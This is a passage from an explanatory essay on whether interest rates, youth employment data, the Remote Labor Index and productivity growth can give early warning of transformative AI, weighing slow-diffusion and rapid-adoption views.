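Assuming extinction instead of explosive growth gives almost the same interest rates, because repayment would be worthless in that case too. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect transformative AI, but they reveal little about whether investors give it a 10% chance, since government borrowing or a change in saving could easily move the rate by a third of a percentage point. A moderate rise in rates would be a weak sign of AI for the same reason, and because a construction boom that required heavy borrowing could also cause one.

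Other economists question whether the relationship holds at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth gives people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar will matter less to them. But if AI leads to a treatment that adds 20 healthy years, people may save as much as they can to buy it. Fear of extinction may also have less effect than the theory implies. Few people would spend their savings over a 20% chance of extinction, since they would regret it if they survived.

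Households competing for wealth before transformative AI arrives could push interest rates up further. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this competition and gets one-year rates of 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% without it. In the model, households accept a productive return on capital below the interest rate because wealth also has strategic value to them. If Maresca is right, a growing gap between the two might be a more specific sign than high rates alone.

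### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records can show changes within months. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for many American employers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could automate their tasks.

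Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no sign of widespread displacement.

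The gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four points in eleven months. Earlier versions of the paper emphasised a figure of 13% for that July, from a method that adjusts for changes at each firm. Anyone comparing that figure with the new headline would wrongly think the gap had widened by six points.

Several details fit AI as the cause. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them, and the declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them. The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms, and it kept growing long after interest rates had peaked. But it shrank when they accounted for occupations' education levels, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap was larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread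 Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, add that after they improved their data, the estimates that adjust for each firm's hiring became more sensitive to the exact method. They describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version, think blaming AI is a mistake. Remote work is one rival explanation. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports that remote work may give employers less reason to hire people who need training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work and still found the gap.

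Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, supports the pattern with government records. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Tucker calls the fall in hiring immediate. That timing casts some doubt on AI as the cause, because few firms could have replaced junior staff with the chatbot of early 2023. Some may have hired less because they expected to be able to later, but rising interest rates would also have cut hiring at about that time.

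Studies in other countries have had mixed results. In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, used administrative records from 2019 to March 2026. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, hires of 21- to 29-year-olds on permanent contracts had fallen by 28% since November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. But the number of permanent contracts ending had also fallen, by 23% and 6% respectively. Young people were finding it harder to get these jobs, but those who already had them were staying longer. Firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as others. A forecaster who tracked only hiring would have overestimated how many jobs had gone. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from DG Trésor, the French treasury, concludes that it is too early to determine the total effect.

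Canadian data give the best reason for caution about treating weak hiring as an early sign of AI's effects. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment had generally grown since late 2022, both in jobs exposed to AI and in those that were not. In November the agency found little evidence that AI was to blame for lower youth hiring, because hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, attribute more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. The problem was concentrated among teenagers, many of whom work in shops and restaurants, where chatbots can do little of the work. Hiring can therefore fall without a rise in dismissals even when AI is not the cause, although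 that pattern looked like a sign of AI in the American data.

Workers in exposed jobs may still be having more trouble than others. The Bank of Canada found that their risk of unemployment had risen since 2019 relative to other workers, mainly because those who were unemployed took longer to find work. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) links the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy, but reports that young people are losing ground in fields related to AI while employment of older workers rises.

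Even if AI caused the whole American gap, the gap would mainly show that existing AI can do some junior office work. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 and someone who expects it to take 40 years would both predict that. If the first person gave such a gap an 80% chance and the second gave it 60%, the likelihood ratio would be 1.33, and seeing the gap would raise a 10% forecast of transformative AI in 2028 only to about 13%.

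### Paid projects that AI can complete

The Remote Labor Index measures something between a benchmark score and an economic effect. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. It uses 240 projects that freelancers did for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and produces its own version. Human evaluators compare this version with the freelancer's, and the agent succeeds if they judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good. The score is the percentage of projects on which the agent succeeds.

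The best agent on the index scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% at high effort, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%, so the record depends heavily on one model. The projects are easier to hand to AI than most jobs because each one has written instructions and a finished product. The index leaves out work that requires long conversations with a client, cooperation with colleagues or physical presence.

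Somebody has to check which projects the AI got right, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI has taken 41.3% of such work. Suppose a freelancer would charge $200, the AI costs $10 to run and checking its work costs $30. Trying the AI first costs $40 and saves $200 whenever the result is acceptable, so it pays if the AI succeeds more than 20% of the time. At 2.5% the client would lose $35 a project on average, and at 41.3% the client would save about $43. If checking costs $100, as it might for a building plan, the AI has to succeed more than 55% of the time, so at 41.3% it is still cheaper to hire the freelancer from the start. With these invented costs, AI could improve steadily for years while clients hardly use it, and then use could rise very quickly in the jobs that are cheap to check.

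### Two readings of the gap

Between October 2025 and November 2026, AI went from failing nearly all the projects to completing two in five, while American productivity grew at an ordinary rate. This is consistent with *AI as Normal Technology* and *AGI is not a milestone*, two 2025 works by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which argue that a technology's effects depend on diffusion, meaning its adoption by people and organisations. Developers first have to turn a new ability into reliable products. Companies then reorganise work around those products, and courts and regulators decide who is liable when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

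They conclude that reaching AGI would not have immediate consequences. An AI that crossed some threshold of general ability would still have to go through the same slow process of adoption, and people might recognise the threshold only in hindsight. A nuclear explosion, by contrast, was unmistakable and immediately changed what governments could do. On this view, forecasters should watch adoption, paying more attention to how many hospitals let AI prescribe drugs than to whether it passes a medical exam.

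Other forecasters accept that AI is spreading slowly through the economy now but doubt that its spread will give enough warning. Much of the most important change could happen in a very small part of the economy. Suppose AI companies employ 20,000 researchers and AI makes each of them ten times as productive. That is like hiring another 180,000 researchers, or about 0.1% of the American workforce, and would hardly show in national statistics. If those researchers then built AI that could plan its own introduction into companies and operate existing software without special products, some of the usual delays in adoption would shrink. Economic data would then go from normal to extraordinary in a short time.

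The lead time of an economic sign therefore depends on the speed of the change it measures. Suppose economists can't be sure AI is affecting productivity until it adds one percentage point to annual growth, and that ten points would be transformative. Getting from one to ten takes 3.3 doublings. If AI's contribution doubles every three years, the sign comes ten years ahead. If it doubles every six months, the sign comes 20 months ahead, and waiting a year for enough data to confirm it leaves only eight months of warning. Economic signs therefore give plenty of warning if change is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but very little if it is much faster.

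More frequent measurement shortens the delay between an economic effect and its publication, but not the delay between an AI ability and its effect. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s, and recommend following many indicators in real time, more as financial traders do. The Stanford group now updates its main employment results every month.

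### What would separate the two readings

Ordinary productivity growth in 2027 would not show which side is right, because both sides expect it. More useful evidence would come from areas where the only barriers to adoption are habit and the effort of checking AI's work. Freelance work is a good example, since clients can switch to AI between projects without reorganising a company or asking a regulator. The thresholds below are illustrative, and each side could propose its own.

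| Observation | Expected if diffusion stays slow | Expected if adoption can accelerate sharply |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on human freelancers for projects like those in the Remote Labor Index, two years after the best score passes 80% | Down by less than a quarter | Down by more than half |
| Time between AI passing a test of some kind of work and most firms using it for that work | About the same for each new ability | Shorter for each new ability |
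| Share of sales going to new firms in which AI does most of the work | Grows slowly, as established firms adapt | Grows quickly at established firms' expense |
| US productivity growth two years after AI can replace an AI company's best researchers | Below 3% | Above 5% |

The last row would provide the most decisive evidence, but too late to help anyone prepare. The freelance figures could provide the first sign, because AI may already be cheap enough to try on projects that are easy to check. They could also understate or overstate AI's progress. Lower prices might lead clients to order many more projects, which would keep spending up even as AI did most of the work, so a forecaster should record the hours people work as well as the money they earn. A recession could cut spending even if AI had no effect, and comparing these projects with freelance work that AI still does badly would help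 rule that out.

If the best score passes 80% and freelancers' hours hold steady for two years, people who expect rapid transformation will need to explain what is blocking adoption in one of the easiest markets to enter. If hours collapse within months, Narayanan and Kapoor could still argue that hospitals and power stations are different, but they would have less reason to assume that AI will take decades to transform office work.
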